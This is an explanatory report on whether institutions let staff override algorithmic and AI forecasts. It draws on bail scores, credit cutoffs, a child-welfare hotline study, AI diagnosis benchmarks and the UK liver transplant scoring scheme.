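# Binding and advisory use of AI forecasts in institutional decisions

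## What it means for a forecast to bind or to advise

Courts, banks, hospitals, insurers and public agencies use computed forecasts to make decisions about people. A judge setting bail may hear how likely the defendant is to miss the court date. A bank scores a credit card applicant before lending, and an insurer estimates how many days a patient will need in a nursing home. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, cite a 2019 count by which over 60% of the US population lives where courts use such tools before trial. Some institutions require staff to act on the forecast, while others let staff consider it and decide differently.

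In this report, a forecast is a stated probability or expected value for an outcome. It is binding if a rule fixed in advance turns it into a decision and nobody may override it. It is advisory if a decision-maker sees it and may depart from it. An override is a decision that differs from the one implied by the forecast or by the recommendation drawn from it.

Liu and colleagues count anything from a simple regression to a large language model as a prediction system, and "AI forecast" has the same broad sense here. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk scores in criminal justice, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) found that most instruments in use rest on classical statistics. The only working machine-learning system they could identify was at Pennsylvania's parole board. Much of what researchers know about "algorithms" in court concerns points tables. The Public Safety Assessment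 (PSA), a prominent US pretrial score, adds up whole-number weights for nine factors, and Kentucky's score of the early 2010s was a list of yes-or-no questions worth up to 24 points.

### Forecast, recommendation and decision

Suppose a hospital model predicts that a patient has a 40% risk of a blood clot if she isn't treated. The hospital's protocol recommends preventive treatment for anyone above 25%. The 40% is the forecast, "treat" is the recommendation, and the doctor's choice to treat her or not is the decision. The protocol's "treat above 25%" is a decision rule, which maps each forecast to an action.

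The 25% threshold cannot be derived from the 40% forecast. Somebody has to set it by weighing the harm against the burdens of treatment. Suppose the treatment always works, and its side effects and costs are a quarter as bad as the harm it prevents. Treating a patient with risk *p* then prevents, on average, *p* times the harm and imposes burdens equal to a quarter of the harm, so it is worth doing when *p* is above 25%. If the treatment prevents only half the cases, the benefit drops to *p*/2 times the harm, the break-even point rises to 50%, and the same patient with the same forecast should go untreated. Liu and colleagues argue more generally that a threshold on baseline risk, meaning the risk without any intervention, addresses only half the problem, because the people at greatest risk need not be the people whom the intervention helps most.

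People often use the word "algorithm" for both a forecast and the recommendation based on it. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) separates the two using a case from Kentucky. In June 2011, a state law began to recommend release without money bail for every defendant with a "low" or "moderate" score. About 90% of cases fell into those two groups, but judges had previously granted such release in only 32% of cases. Recommending release for scores below 4 points would have matched the judges' existing practice, but the legislature recommended it for scores below 14. The score was the same before and after the law. The legislature apparently wanted more people released and used the cutoff to ask judges to release them.

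Institutions can also change a cutoff without replacing the model. The FDIC (2024), a US bank regulator, has a manual for examiners of credit card lending, with text dating from 2007. It lists adjusting the cutoff score among the most common and often the easiest responses when borrowers' behaviour drifts from the model. Minnesota is now doing something similar with probation. According to the Minnesota Department of Corrections' *Meeting Minutes* (2026), a statewide validation found that the LS/CMI, the score probation agencies use for the risk of reoffending, was weaker than expected and not viable in the long term. The state is discussing a replacement, and in the meantime it plans to have recalibrated cut points in use by July 2027, according to the department's *Updates from Risk and Needs WG* (2026).

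### From information to rule

Between a number that a judge may ignore and a number that ends the matter there are several intermediate arrangements. From weak authority to strong, they run roughly like this:

1. Information only. Before June 2011, Kentucky's pretrial officers could tell a judge the defendant's risk level over the phone, with no advice attached.
2. A recommendation. After June 2011 the same phone call included the recommendation of release without money bail, which a judge could decline by saying a few words, such as "flight risk".
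3. A default that needs written reasons to leave. Under the draft of the Minnesota Department of Corrections' *Statewide Risk and Needs Assessment Policy*, overriding the score's risk level takes approval and a documented rationale.
4. A limited number of overrides. The same Minnesota draft calls for further investigation once overrides pass 10% of cases, which makes it a soft cap.
5. Staff targets for agreement. NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, set its case managers a target for 2023 of keeping patients' nursing-home stays within 1% of the days that an algorithm projected.
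6. A rule without exceptions. A bank with a single cutoff score, as the FDIC defines it, extends credit at or above the score and refuses it below.

Pure cases of the last kind are hard to find. The FDIC notes that even in card lending, some banks have a person review applications with scores near the cutoff. Intermediate arrangements vary. US federal probation officers may override a risk classification for certain policy-related reasons, including sex offences and mental health issues, according to *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision*. The size of a cap is also a policy choice. The Minnesota Department of Corrections' earlier *MN RNA Policy Draft* put the trigger at 20%.

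### Formal authority and effective discretion

NaviHealth's target is an odd fit for that list, because officially the company's forecast had hardly any authority. UnitedHealth described the tool as a guide and stated that medical directors made coverage decisions under Medicare's criteria. Ross and Herman (2023), reporting for the health news outlet STAT, obtained internal documents and spoke to former case managers, who said that missing the target exposed them to discipline and possibly dismissal. The target was 3% in 2022 and was later tightened. It applied to a case manager's patients as a group, so if the algorithm allotted ten patients 100 days between them, they could stay 101 in total. UnitedHealth said it was false that it gave staff incentives to use the tool to deny care, and described the target as one of several performance measures. The dispute is in court, where a suit that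 patients' families filed in November 2023 has survived a major challenge, according to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*.

If the former employees are right, a formally advisory forecast came close to binding the people who worked with it. Formal authority therefore has to be considered alongside effective discretion, which is how far people can depart from a forecast in practice, regardless of the rule. Effective discretion can also be much wider than the people who wrote the rule hoped. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* reports that, when a pretrial instrument recommended release, 15% of judges followed the recommendation less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed it more than 70% of the time.

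The override rate, the share of cases in which people depart from the recommendation, is the obvious measure of effective discretion, but it depends on which cases are counted. In Sedgwick County's *2021 KDAI Override Report*, which covers a Kansas score for deciding whether to detain juveniles, staff made 70 overrides in 830 assessments, or 8%. But detention was mandatory in 207 of those assessments, so staff had nothing to decide. Excluding them raises the rate to 11%. If Minnesota's 10% trigger had applied in Sedgwick County, whether anyone investigated would have depended on whether the mandatory cases were counted. A more serious problem is that the override rate measures how often people depart from the recommendation, while discretion concerns how often they could. A doctor who never departs from the protocol may be free to do so and content with it, or she may be afraid of losing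 her job.

A better measure is the change in treatment right at the cutoff. In the hospital, a patient at 24% risk and a patient at 26% are medically almost the same. If doctors responded only to the risk, the share of patients they treat would rise smoothly through the 25% cutoff. If the share instead jumps from 30% just below the cutoff to 70% just above it, the recommendation accounts for about 40 percentage points. Under a rule without exceptions, the share would jump from 0% to 100%.

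Albright applied this idea in Kentucky, where judges heard only the risk level, not the points. They were told that a defendant with 13 points was "moderate" and one with 14 was "high", and those labels alone could cause a jump. She therefore compared the jump after June 2011 with the jump before it. She then adjusted for the law's requirement that judges consider the risk level, which she estimates they had already been doing in about 80% of cases. After this adjustment, release without money bail still rose by 30–40% among defendants near the line, which better information cannot explain. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected judges, since the legislature would now take part of the blame if a release went wrong. Her method measures the effect of a recommendation only on borderline cases.

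A high rate of agreement alone doesn't establish either kind of authority. Suppose the hospital's model recommends treatment for 100 patients, and two doctors each review all 100 and treat 95. Without the model, the first doctor would have treated 93 of them and the second only 50. Both doctors agree with the model equally often, but it changed the second doctor's decisions far more than the first's. The second doctor may have changed for a good reason, because the forecasts are right, or through automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it.

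Finding out whether a forecast influences decisions requires a comparison with people who did not see it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the first randomised field trial of this sort, in which some judges' decisions came with recommendations from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) and others did not. Judges who had the recommendations followed them 70% of the time, but their error rates in predicting who would reoffend did not differ significantly from the control group's. Someone who knew only the 70% figure might have guessed that the score had a large effect.

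### Calibration, private information and selective labels

Whether people *should* follow a forecast depends first on whether its probabilities are right. If the model assigns a 40% risk to each of 100 patients, it is calibrated at that level when about 40 of them would suffer the harm without treatment. If only 20 would, following the protocol means treating 100 people whose true average risk is below the hospital's treatment threshold.

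A model can be well calibrated without being able to tell patients apart. On a ward where one patient in five comes to harm, a model that assigns everyone 20% is perfectly calibrated but no help in choosing whom to treat. Researchers usually report how well a model tells cases apart, using the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who goes on to have the outcome scored higher than a randomly chosen person who does not. A coin toss gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review that found values between 0.64 and 0.73 for six pretrial tools, and they note that very few validation studies report calibration. That may be tolerable for an advisory score, since a good ranking is enough to allocate ten scarce beds. But a binding rule with a 25% threshold works as intended only if people scored at 25% have the outcome about 25% of the time. Many court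 tools could not meet that standard even in principle, because they report categories such as "moderate", which can't be checked against how often the outcome occurs without a stated probability.

Models can also fail badly outside the settings where they were developed. The Epic Sepsis Model is widely used in hospitals to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Liu and colleagues cite an external validation in which it missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients.

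Suppose the model is calibrated, but the doctor has information it lacks. Of the 100 patients at 40%, she notices 20 who are up and walking about, which the hospital's records do not show. Only 4 of those 20 would come to harm without treatment, a risk of 20%. Of the other 80, 36 would, a risk of 45%. The total is still 40 in 100, so the model's forecast is correct for the group. But the doctor is right to override it for the 20 walkers, because their risk is under the line. What she noticed is private information, meaning facts about a case that are available to the decision-maker but not to the model. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi offer a defendant's remorse or a gang tattoo as courtroom examples. They also point out that judges are affected by noise, such as a defendant's demeanour, and by their own fatigue. A doctor who merely believes she can spot the safe patients, and in effect picks 20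 at random, leaves 8 to come to harm, compared with 4 for the observant doctor, even though both have an override rate of 20%.

The selective labels problem makes it hard to tell from outcomes which doctor is which. Labels are the recorded outcomes that analysts learn from, and institutions see them only for some decisions. The observant doctor treated 80 patients and left 20 untreated, so outcomes without treatment are known only for those 20. Four of them came to harm. An analyst who compares that 20% with the model's forecast of 40% will conclude that the forecast was twice as high as it should have been, when it was exactly right and the doctor had left the safer patients untreated.

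The same gap appears in courts, where nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released, and in lending, where nobody sees a rejected applicant repay. According to the FDIC's manual, a typical sample for building a score has at least 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 rejected applicants, and modellers make assumptions about how the rejected applicants would have behaved. Lending to them to find out would cost too much. A binding forecast makes the gap complete. If the hospital treats everyone above 25% without exception, it has no untreated patients above that line and loses the most direct evidence of whether its forecasts for that group are still right. Allowing overrides leaves some untreated patients to observe, though they are a biased sample.

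People disagree about how much authority a forecast should have partly because they disagree about whether overrides add more private information than noise, and whether anyone can tell in advance whose overrides will. They also disagree about whether a forecast of "40%" still means a 40% chance of harm once it triggers treatment that prevents the harm. A proper scoring rule pays forecasters so that honest reporting earns the most on average, but it is not obvious that honesty still pays best when the report also affects what happens next, or that a hospital or borrower with a stake in the decision won't manipulate the inputs. Other disagreements concern whether a right to override means much to a tired doctor or a case manager with a 1% target, and who should be held responsible when the decision turns out badly.

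## The case for making decisions follow the forecast

The oldest research in favour of binding forecasts comes from psychology. Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) compared two ways of predicting outcomes such as whether a prisoner would stay out of jail on parole. In the clinical method, an expert weighs the facts of the case in his head. In the actuarial method, a formula combines them and nobody adjusts the result. Meehl found about 20 studies in which the expert and the formula used the same information. The expert never did better, even though many of the formulas were far from optimal.

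In 1966 Jack Sawyer added studies in which clinicians had interviews or other information that the formula lacked, and he still found no evidence that they predicted better. This matters because experts normally talk to people as well as read their files, so limiting them to the formula's information could put them at a disadvantage. By the time Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl published *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), reviewers could draw on around a hundred comparisons, and the pattern had held. Experts still have plenty to do when a formula makes the prediction. In one of the early studies, the "facts" in the equation were psychiatric staff's own impressions of their patients, and the formula only combined them.

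The standard figures come from Grove, Zald and colleagues' *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), a meta-analysis of 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33–47% of the studies and experts in 6–16%. Many of the rest were close to ties, and even a tie is some reason to prefer the formula, because it costs less than an expert's time. In a 1996 preface, quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl put the share of studies favouring the clinician at no more than 5%.

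The philosophers Bishop and Trout draw a very strong conclusion from this literature. They argue that experts facing high-stakes judgments would sometimes do better to have a bright child work out the answer from an easy formula, and then do what the child says.

The arguments for forbidding overrides concern what goes wrong when people decide case by case whether to follow the formula. Better prediction alone doesn't justify a ban, since an expert could see the formula's answer and adopt it whenever she has nothing to add.

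### Consistency

In 1974 Dawes and Bernard Corrigan showed that the weights in a formula matter surprisingly little. Simple sums with improvised or even random weights did well against human judges, as long as each factor counted in the right direction. So a plausible reason formulas outperform judges is that they always give the same answer to the same facts.

At the hospital with the 25% threshold, a blood clot is four times as bad as the treatment that prevents it. Suppose the hospital has 100 patients at 40% risk and 100 at 10%. Under a binding rule, doctors treat everyone in the riskier group, which does as much harm as 25 clots, and nobody in the safer group, where 10 people then have clots. The total harm equals 35 clots. Suppose instead that a doctor applies the same threshold without bias, but fatigue and distraction lead her to the wrong choice for one patient in five in each group.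 She also treats 100 patients, but 16 of the untreated patients have clots, so the total harm equals 41 clots. Her inconsistency does as much harm as six extra clots. It also means that two patients with identical records may get different care because one of them arrived at the end of a shift.

The argument depends on the forecasts being roughly right. If the model mistakenly puts the riskier patients at 20%, the rule leaves all 200 untreated and 50 of them have clots, which is worse than the 41 under the wavering doctor. A binding formula also repeats the same mistake for every patient it misjudges, while twenty doctors tend to make different mistakes.

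### Commitment

The argument from consistency depends on human error, but Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, gave economists a reason to prefer rules even when officials make no errors. Before then, according to the survey *Rules versus discretion in monetary policy*, discretion seemed certain to do at least as well as any rule, because an official with discretion could always choose to do what a good rule required.

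Kydland and Prescott's simplest counterexample is a flood plain. Society would prefer that nobody build houses there, but once the houses exist, the government's best choice is to protect them with dams and levees. People can predict this, so they build, and the government pays for the levees. Each of its decisions is the best one available at the time, but it would have done better if it had been unable to protect the houses, because then nobody would have built them.

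Their main application was inflation. In their model, unemployment falls below its natural rate only when inflation is higher than people expected:

unemployment = natural rate + λ × (expected inflation − actual inflation)

Here λ is a positive constant. Suppose λ is 1, the natural rate of unemployment is 5%, and everyone agrees that the loss to society is the square of inflation plus four times unemployment. If people expect no inflation and get none, the loss is 20. But while they expect none, an official can create 2% inflation, which lowers unemployment to 3% and the loss to 16. People understand this temptation, so they come to expect 2%. Delivering 2% then leaves unemployment at 5% and the loss at 24, while returning to zero would raise unemployment to 7% and the loss to 28. The official therefore delivers 2% every year, with no benefit to employment. A rule of zero inflation would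 have kept the loss at 20.

Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that Kydland and Prescott's result surprised people because the problem arises even when all households are identical. Bad policy is easy to explain when a ruler is greedy or a society is divided.

The same reasoning applies to forecasts. Suppose an agency announces that it will build no levees for new houses on land where its model estimates the risk of flooding at more than 1% a year. If the forecast is advisory, builders can expect officials to take pity once the houses are finished and build the levees anyway. The forecast then deters nobody, however accurate it is, and the agency ends up making exceptions that are each sensible on their own. If the forecast is binding and builders believe the agency will follow it, they build elsewhere.

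This argument is strong where people can foresee the decision and change their behaviour beforehand, as borrowers and builders can. It has little force in a hospital, where a patient's risk of a blood clot doesn't depend on whether they expect the doctor to follow the protocol. The argument also requires a rule that officials can't quietly drop. Kydland and Prescott recommended simple rules, so that any departure would be obvious, and procedures that make the rules slow to change. But a simple, public rule is easier to game.

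### Testing a rule before anyone uses it

An institution can test a written rule on last year's cases before applying it to anyone. It can count how many people the rule would have detained and how often it would have been wrong about each group, then change the cutoff and count again. It can't test a judge this way, because she might decide the same cases differently the second time, and the institution would learn little about how her successor would decide them.

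An institution can audit its decisions by testing the forecast alone only if the decisions follow the forecast. When staff may override it, the institution must also check how they use it, and keep checking as staff change. This is a large part of why binding rules appeal to people who care about auditing.

Testing can expose bad tools. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of nine instruments used in sentencing. The instruments' AUC, a measure of how well a score ranks people, ranged from 0.82 down to 0.42, which is worse than chance. But the tester has to choose the right measure. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that if fewer than 5% of arrestees reoffend, a model that never predicts reoffending is right more than 95% of the time. Outsiders also need to see how a tool produces its scores. Equivant, the company behind the widely used COMPAS score, publishes so little about how the score works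 that researchers have had to reconstruct its likely structure.

Selective labels are a harder problem for auditors, who can't tell directly from last year's court files what would have happened under a rule that released different people.

### The New York bail study

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, partly overcame this problem using bail cases from New York City. They trained a machine-learning model to predict which defendants would fail to appear in court, the only risk that New York law let judges consider. They call failure to appear "crime" in their headline figures.

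The method relies on New York courts assigning cases to judges roughly at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants, 16 of whom fail to appear, and a strict judge releases 70. The model then picks the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 80 to jail, and five of those ten are among the 16. That leaves 70 people released, 11 of whom fail to appear. If 13 of the strict judge's 70 fail to appear, the model chose better than the strict judge. The comparison requires no guesses about how jailed defendants would have behaved, because the lenient judge released all 80 people the model chose from.

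This comparison can only test the effect of jailing more people than a lenient judge would. To estimate what a complete policy might achieve, Kleinberg and colleagues also simulated a court that ranks every defendant by predicted risk and releases the lowest-risk defendants first. In the simulation, crime fell by up to 24.7% if the jailing rate stayed the same, or jailing fell by up to 41.9% if the crime rate did. A city could choose either of these gains or a smaller amount of both.

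The simulated court releases some people whom real judges jailed, so the researchers had to guess how those people would have behaved. They assumed that they would have behaved like released defendants with similar recorded characteristics, such as age, charge and criminal history. If judges jailed them partly because of warning signs that weren't in the records, they would be riskier than those released defendants, and the true gains would be smaller. The comparison between lenient and strict judges supports the model's ranking of people whom lenient judges release, but it can't show how people jailed by every judge would behave. The simulation also treats defendants' behaviour as fixed and assumes that the court always follows the ranking. The 24.7% is therefore an estimate for a binding forecast, and a court that only showed judges the score would have no reason to expect the same gain.

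Another objection is that a judge who releases a risky defendant may have predicted his behaviour correctly but cared more about something else, such as avoiding violent crime or racial inequity. Kleinberg and colleagues examined both of these aims. Under the simulated policy, every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the policy could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities. This is a good answer for measurable aims, but it doesn't address the case of a judge who releases a man because his children have nobody else to look after them, if the court's data contain nothing about his children.

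Ashesh Rambachan, an economist, addressed the objection more generally by looking for decisions that accurate predictions could not explain under any of a broad range of aims a judge might have. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports his estimate that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. For those judges, the defence that they had other priorities looks weak. The figure is a minimum, so some of the other judges may make such mistakes too.

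New York is also among the cases more favourable to algorithms. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the results of comparing algorithms with human judgment in criminal justice as mixed overall. They also found mixed evidence that machine learning predicts crime better than older statistical methods, perhaps because court records contain only a few useful facts about each person.

### What AI forecasters can do now

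Language models can work with far more than a few recorded facts and can forecast one-off events that have no table of past cases. The Forecasting Research Institute compares them with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. It scores each forecast on the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, so lower scores are better. In October 2025 the superforecasters were still ahead, with an average score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best model. The institute projected from the trend that the models would catch up around November 2026. If the trend held, the two are now roughly level.

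AI has a larger lead over humans in medicine. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) reported that the company's MAI-DxO system reached the right diagnosis in 83% of very hard cases, compared with 36% for general physicians who had reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. A diagnosis isn't a forecast in the usual sense, because it concerns what a patient already has, but a hospital that adopts the system must also decide whether doctors may depart from its conclusions.

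*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the test, which turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations. The physician or AI system starts with two or three sentences about the patient and can ask questions, order tests or commit to one final diagnosis. A language model with the full case file releases only what the participant requests, and invents a realistic result when the file lacks one. Physicians who checked 508 of its replies flagged eight as possible problems and concluded that none had given away the diagnosis. Another language model grades the final diagnosis, which counts as correct if it would lead to largely the same treatment as the published one.

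The test is much closer to a doctor's work than a multiple-choice exam is, and the gap between 83% and 36% is very large. But it is still a simulation. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that it did not establish what happens to patients, and that Microsoft is planning a hospital study. The journal publishes unusual cases, so the results don't show how often the system would wrongly diagnose rare diseases in people with a cold. Participants also receive everything as text, so they miss whatever a doctor might notice in the room.

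Even a perfect test would leave some of the decision open. In the 2025 version, one setting of MAI-DxO got 79.9% of cases right at an average cost of $2,397 for visits and tests, while another got 85.5% right at $7,184. The second setting costs about $85,000 for each additional correct diagnosis. Whether that is worth it depends on what else the hospital could do with the money and how much patients mind the extra tests. The hospital would face a similar choice with a more accurate system.

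Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish whether a machine predicts better than a person from what happens when the person receives its advice, and they warn that answering the first question does not answer the second. An excellent forecast has little effect if judges disregard it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found at most modest effects in courts where judges kept the final word, which someone who favours binding forecasts can reasonably take as support. But the benchmark compared doctors working alone with a system working alone. To decide who should have the final word, a hospital would need to compare patients whose doctors had to follow the system with patients whose doctors could overrule it.

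## The case for letting people override the forecast

Defenders of overrides argue that someone who can see both the formula's answer and the case itself should do better than the formula alone, because she can follow the formula in ordinary cases and depart from it when she knows something important that it leaves out. They rarely claim that people predict better than formulas on average.

Meehl's 1954 book began the case for formulas, but it also contains the standard example against following them blindly. A formula predicts that a man will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, because he goes most weeks. An observer who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. Collecting more data would hardly help, because broken legs are so rare that records of past cinema trips contain almost none.

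The usual objection to letting people override a forecast is that they do it too often. Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded in 1989 that when experts may adjust a formula's answers freely, they worsen more answers than they improve. This can happen even when the experts notice something relevant. Suppose a formula predicts that each of 1,000 men will go to the cinema, and 900 of them do. An observer overrides it for ten men with broken legs, who all stay at home, and for 40 men who look tired, eight of whom stay at home. Tired men do stay at home more often, 20% of the time instead of 10%, but overriding the formula for them corrects eight predictions and makes 32 correct ones wrong. The observer ends up right about 886 men, while the formula alone was right about 900. If she had overridden it only for the men with broken legs, she would have been right about 910.

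To justify an override, a clue has to be strong enough to reverse the decision, and how strong that is depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose a doctor at the hospital with the 25% threshold treats 20 patients against the protocol because she thinks the model has put their risk too low, and six of them would otherwise have had clots. She treated 14 people needlessly but still did some good overall, because the 20 treatments did as much harm as five clots and prevented six. Withholding treatment against the protocol helps only if fewer than a quarter of those patients go on to have clots. A hospital that judged overrides by how often they "turned out right" would therefore be too hard on doctors who add treatment and too easy on those who withhold it.

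### Wrong scores on a child-welfare hotline

People may also need to override a forecast because the model or its inputs are wrong. It is hard to study whether they notice these errors, because it would be unethical to deliberately give false scores to staff who are deciding which children might be in danger. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a place where staff were given false scores by accident.

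In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff take calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide which ones the county should investigate. From August 2016 they also saw a risk score from 1 to 20. One statistical model estimated the chance that the authorities would remove a child from home, and another estimated the chance that somebody would call about the child again. The screen showed the highest score from either model for any child in the case. If the removal score was 18 or more, the screen labelled an investigation "mandatory", but staff could still decline to investigate with a supervisor's approval.

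A fault then caused some database queries to return zeros, so a family's history with the child-welfare system could drop out of the calculation. Most scores were still correct or close to it, but some were far off. De-Arteaga and colleagues worked out what the scores should have been in 11,802 cases and compared them with the scores staff saw and the decisions they made. They left out cases the law required the county to investigate, because staff had no choice about those.

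Staff paid attention to the tool. They investigated 71% of the cases that should have had the mandatory label, up from 58% before the tool arrived. But they often disagreed with it. They investigated 66% of the cases labelled mandatory on screen, and only 57% of those where the label was a mistake. The 66% includes the mistaken labels, so the gap between correctly and mistakenly labelled cases was wider than nine points.

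Staff were better at catching scores that were too low than scores that were too high, which they clearly discounted only in the top band. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the others. When a case deserved the mandatory label, they were about as likely to investigate it even if the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low as they were when the label appeared.

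An "error" in this study is a gap between the displayed score and the score the model would have produced with the right inputs. Staff who resisted the errors were therefore acting in line with the corrected score, which could itself have been wrong about the family. There is some evidence that they were right about the families too. In the 11–15 band, social workers who visited provided services in more than half of the investigated cases with scores that were too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases. But the decision to provide services is a second official's judgment, and it is available only for families the hotline staff chose to investigate.

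The staff also had advantages that many reviewers lack. They heard the call, they could look up the family's records in a separate system that still held the correct values, and they had done the job before the score was introduced. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired later would do as well. The study is good evidence for allowing overrides by people who have their own access to the facts, but much weaker evidence for allowing them by people who see only the score.

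### The UK's liver transplant scheme

Surgeons in the UK had ample access to the facts about their patients but, for most livers, could not change how patients were ranked. Before 2018, livers went to transplant centres by region and each centre ranked its own patients by need, according to *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, by Allen, Taylor and colleagues. In March 2018 the UK's organ allocation body, NHS Blood and Transplant, introduced a national ranking for livers from donors who had died by brain death. For most adults, the ranking depends on a Transplant Benefit Score.

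The score uses 28 facts about the patient and the donor to make two forecasts: how long the patient would live with this liver, and how long without a transplant. Both forecasts stop at five years, because the developers had that much follow-up data readily available. In simplified form:

score = expected years of life in the next five with the transplant − expected years of life in the next five without it

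The patient with the highest score gets the offer, and if that patient declines, the offer passes to the next.

Narayanan, Wang and colleagues explain in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* why the five-year limit matters so much. About 85% of recipients survive for five years, so the forecast with a transplant is roughly 4.5 of the next five years for most patients, whatever their age. The ranking therefore depends mostly on how soon each patient would die without a new liver. Suppose that without a transplant a man of 65 would live one more year and a woman of 30 would live three. He scores 3.5 and she scores 1.5, so he gets the liver. If he would live 12 years with it and she would live 40, he gains 11 years, while she would have gained 37.

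NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* lists both fewer deaths on the waiting list and more years of life gained among the expected benefits. Helping whoever would die soonest is a reasonable aim, but the five-year limit makes it harder to add years of life. A patient group pointed this out in 2015, three years before the scheme began.

Critics found that the score treated two groups of patients implausibly, one of which was people with liver cancer. If two patients were otherwise identical, the model predicted that the one with cancer would live longer without a transplant, which lowered that patient's priority. This may be because the developers used separate models for patients with and without cancer, built on different groups of people. In the scheme's first three years, cancer patients rarely received livers through the score. *Implausible algorithm output in UK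 liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) raised the problem in the *Lancet* and argued for more transparency.

The other group was younger patients. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the *Financial Times* in 2023 that nobody under 45 could score high enough to get priority, however ill they were. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint response from seven patient groups, cites a modelling study in which some older patients who were too well to meet the minimum criteria for the waiting list had a higher predicted benefit than many severely ill younger ones. Younger patients waited 156 days longer on average than patients over 60, according to NHS figures reported in TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm following longer waits*. But agediscrimination.info's *Algorithmic bias age discrimination contributing to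 liver transplant waiting times* reports that younger patients also waited longer before 2018, so the score can't account for all of that gap.

Other specialists defended the scheme in a reply relayed by a reader's comment on the article by Narayanan and colleagues. They argued that young people with cancer have more stable livers and do badly after early transplants because the cancer returns. They also credited the score with reducing deaths on the waiting list. Narayanan and colleagues accept that the new system saved more lives than the old one, but suspect that national sharing of livers may explain some of the improvement. The official figures are less clear. Before the scheme, 10–11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, and afterwards the figure varied between 6% and 12%, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering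 Scheme Ninety Month Review*.

A surgeon who thought the ranking was wrong could do little about it. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Compliance with Sequential Data Collection Submission* describes how transplant centres send in their patients' data and a central computer run scores and ranks them. The surgeon could decline a liver on behalf of the patient at the top, but it would then go to the next person in the ranking, who might be at another hospital. The *Financial Times* found that doctors could not override the ranking and patients could not appeal against it. Anyone who wanted a different formula had to persuade the committee that sets the rules.

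Surgeons had more freedom with livers from donors whose hearts had stopped, because the scheme left decisions about these livers to individual centres. They made up about a quarter of transplants in the scheme's first seven and a half years. PSC Support's *NLOS* statement of September 2025 calls these livers a lifeline for some people with primary sclerosing cholangitis (PSC), a bile-duct disease that often begins in early adulthood, because doctors could give them to patients whom the score disadvantaged.

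NHS Blood and Transplant has changed the score twice. In October 2022 it re-estimated the models, partly to correct the problem with cancer, but kept the five-year limit. In May 2023 it stopped counting whether a patient was in hospital. A formal review in 2025 proposed larger changes. According to PSC Support's description of a draft, these included a score based on need that takes quality of life into account, an end to using age as an unadjusted factor, a public calculator and an immediate appeals process. The review also noted that some changes agreed earlier had not been made after more than five years. By December 2025 the review was complete and moving into implementation, according to Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*.

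Letting surgeons override the ranking may not have been the best remedy. A surgeon with a rapidly declining 30-year-old patient would have had good reason to distrust it. But the five-year limit affected every young patient, and overrides would have helped only those whose surgeons understood the problem and were willing to push for an exception. Each override would also have taken a liver from another patient, usually one the surgeon had never met. Surgeons see their own patients suffer, so they are likely to see some of them as exceptions.

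Changing the rule helps everyone in the same position at once. NHS Blood and Transplant has just done this for hearts, according to The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026). Children had been behind adults in the queue for hearts from donors aged 16 or over, but will get much higher priority after pressure from doctors and families. But rules change slowly, and people on a transplant list can't always wait. Overrides might have sped up the correction of the liver score, since a series of overrides with written reasons for patients under 45 would have been hard for the committee to miss.

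### Mercy, need and the right to be heard

Even a perfect forecast of survival would leave out some of what patients care about. A patient who had waited more than three years for a liver told PSC Support, "I wasn’t living; I was existing." Others described plans for suicide, or itching so severe that they couldn't sleep. Their need was much greater than their risk of death suggested. Some patients also thought the ranking ignored what people deserve. Trivedi said they found the treatment of younger people especially unfair because many had been born with liver disease, while older patients had more often damaged their livers by drinking.

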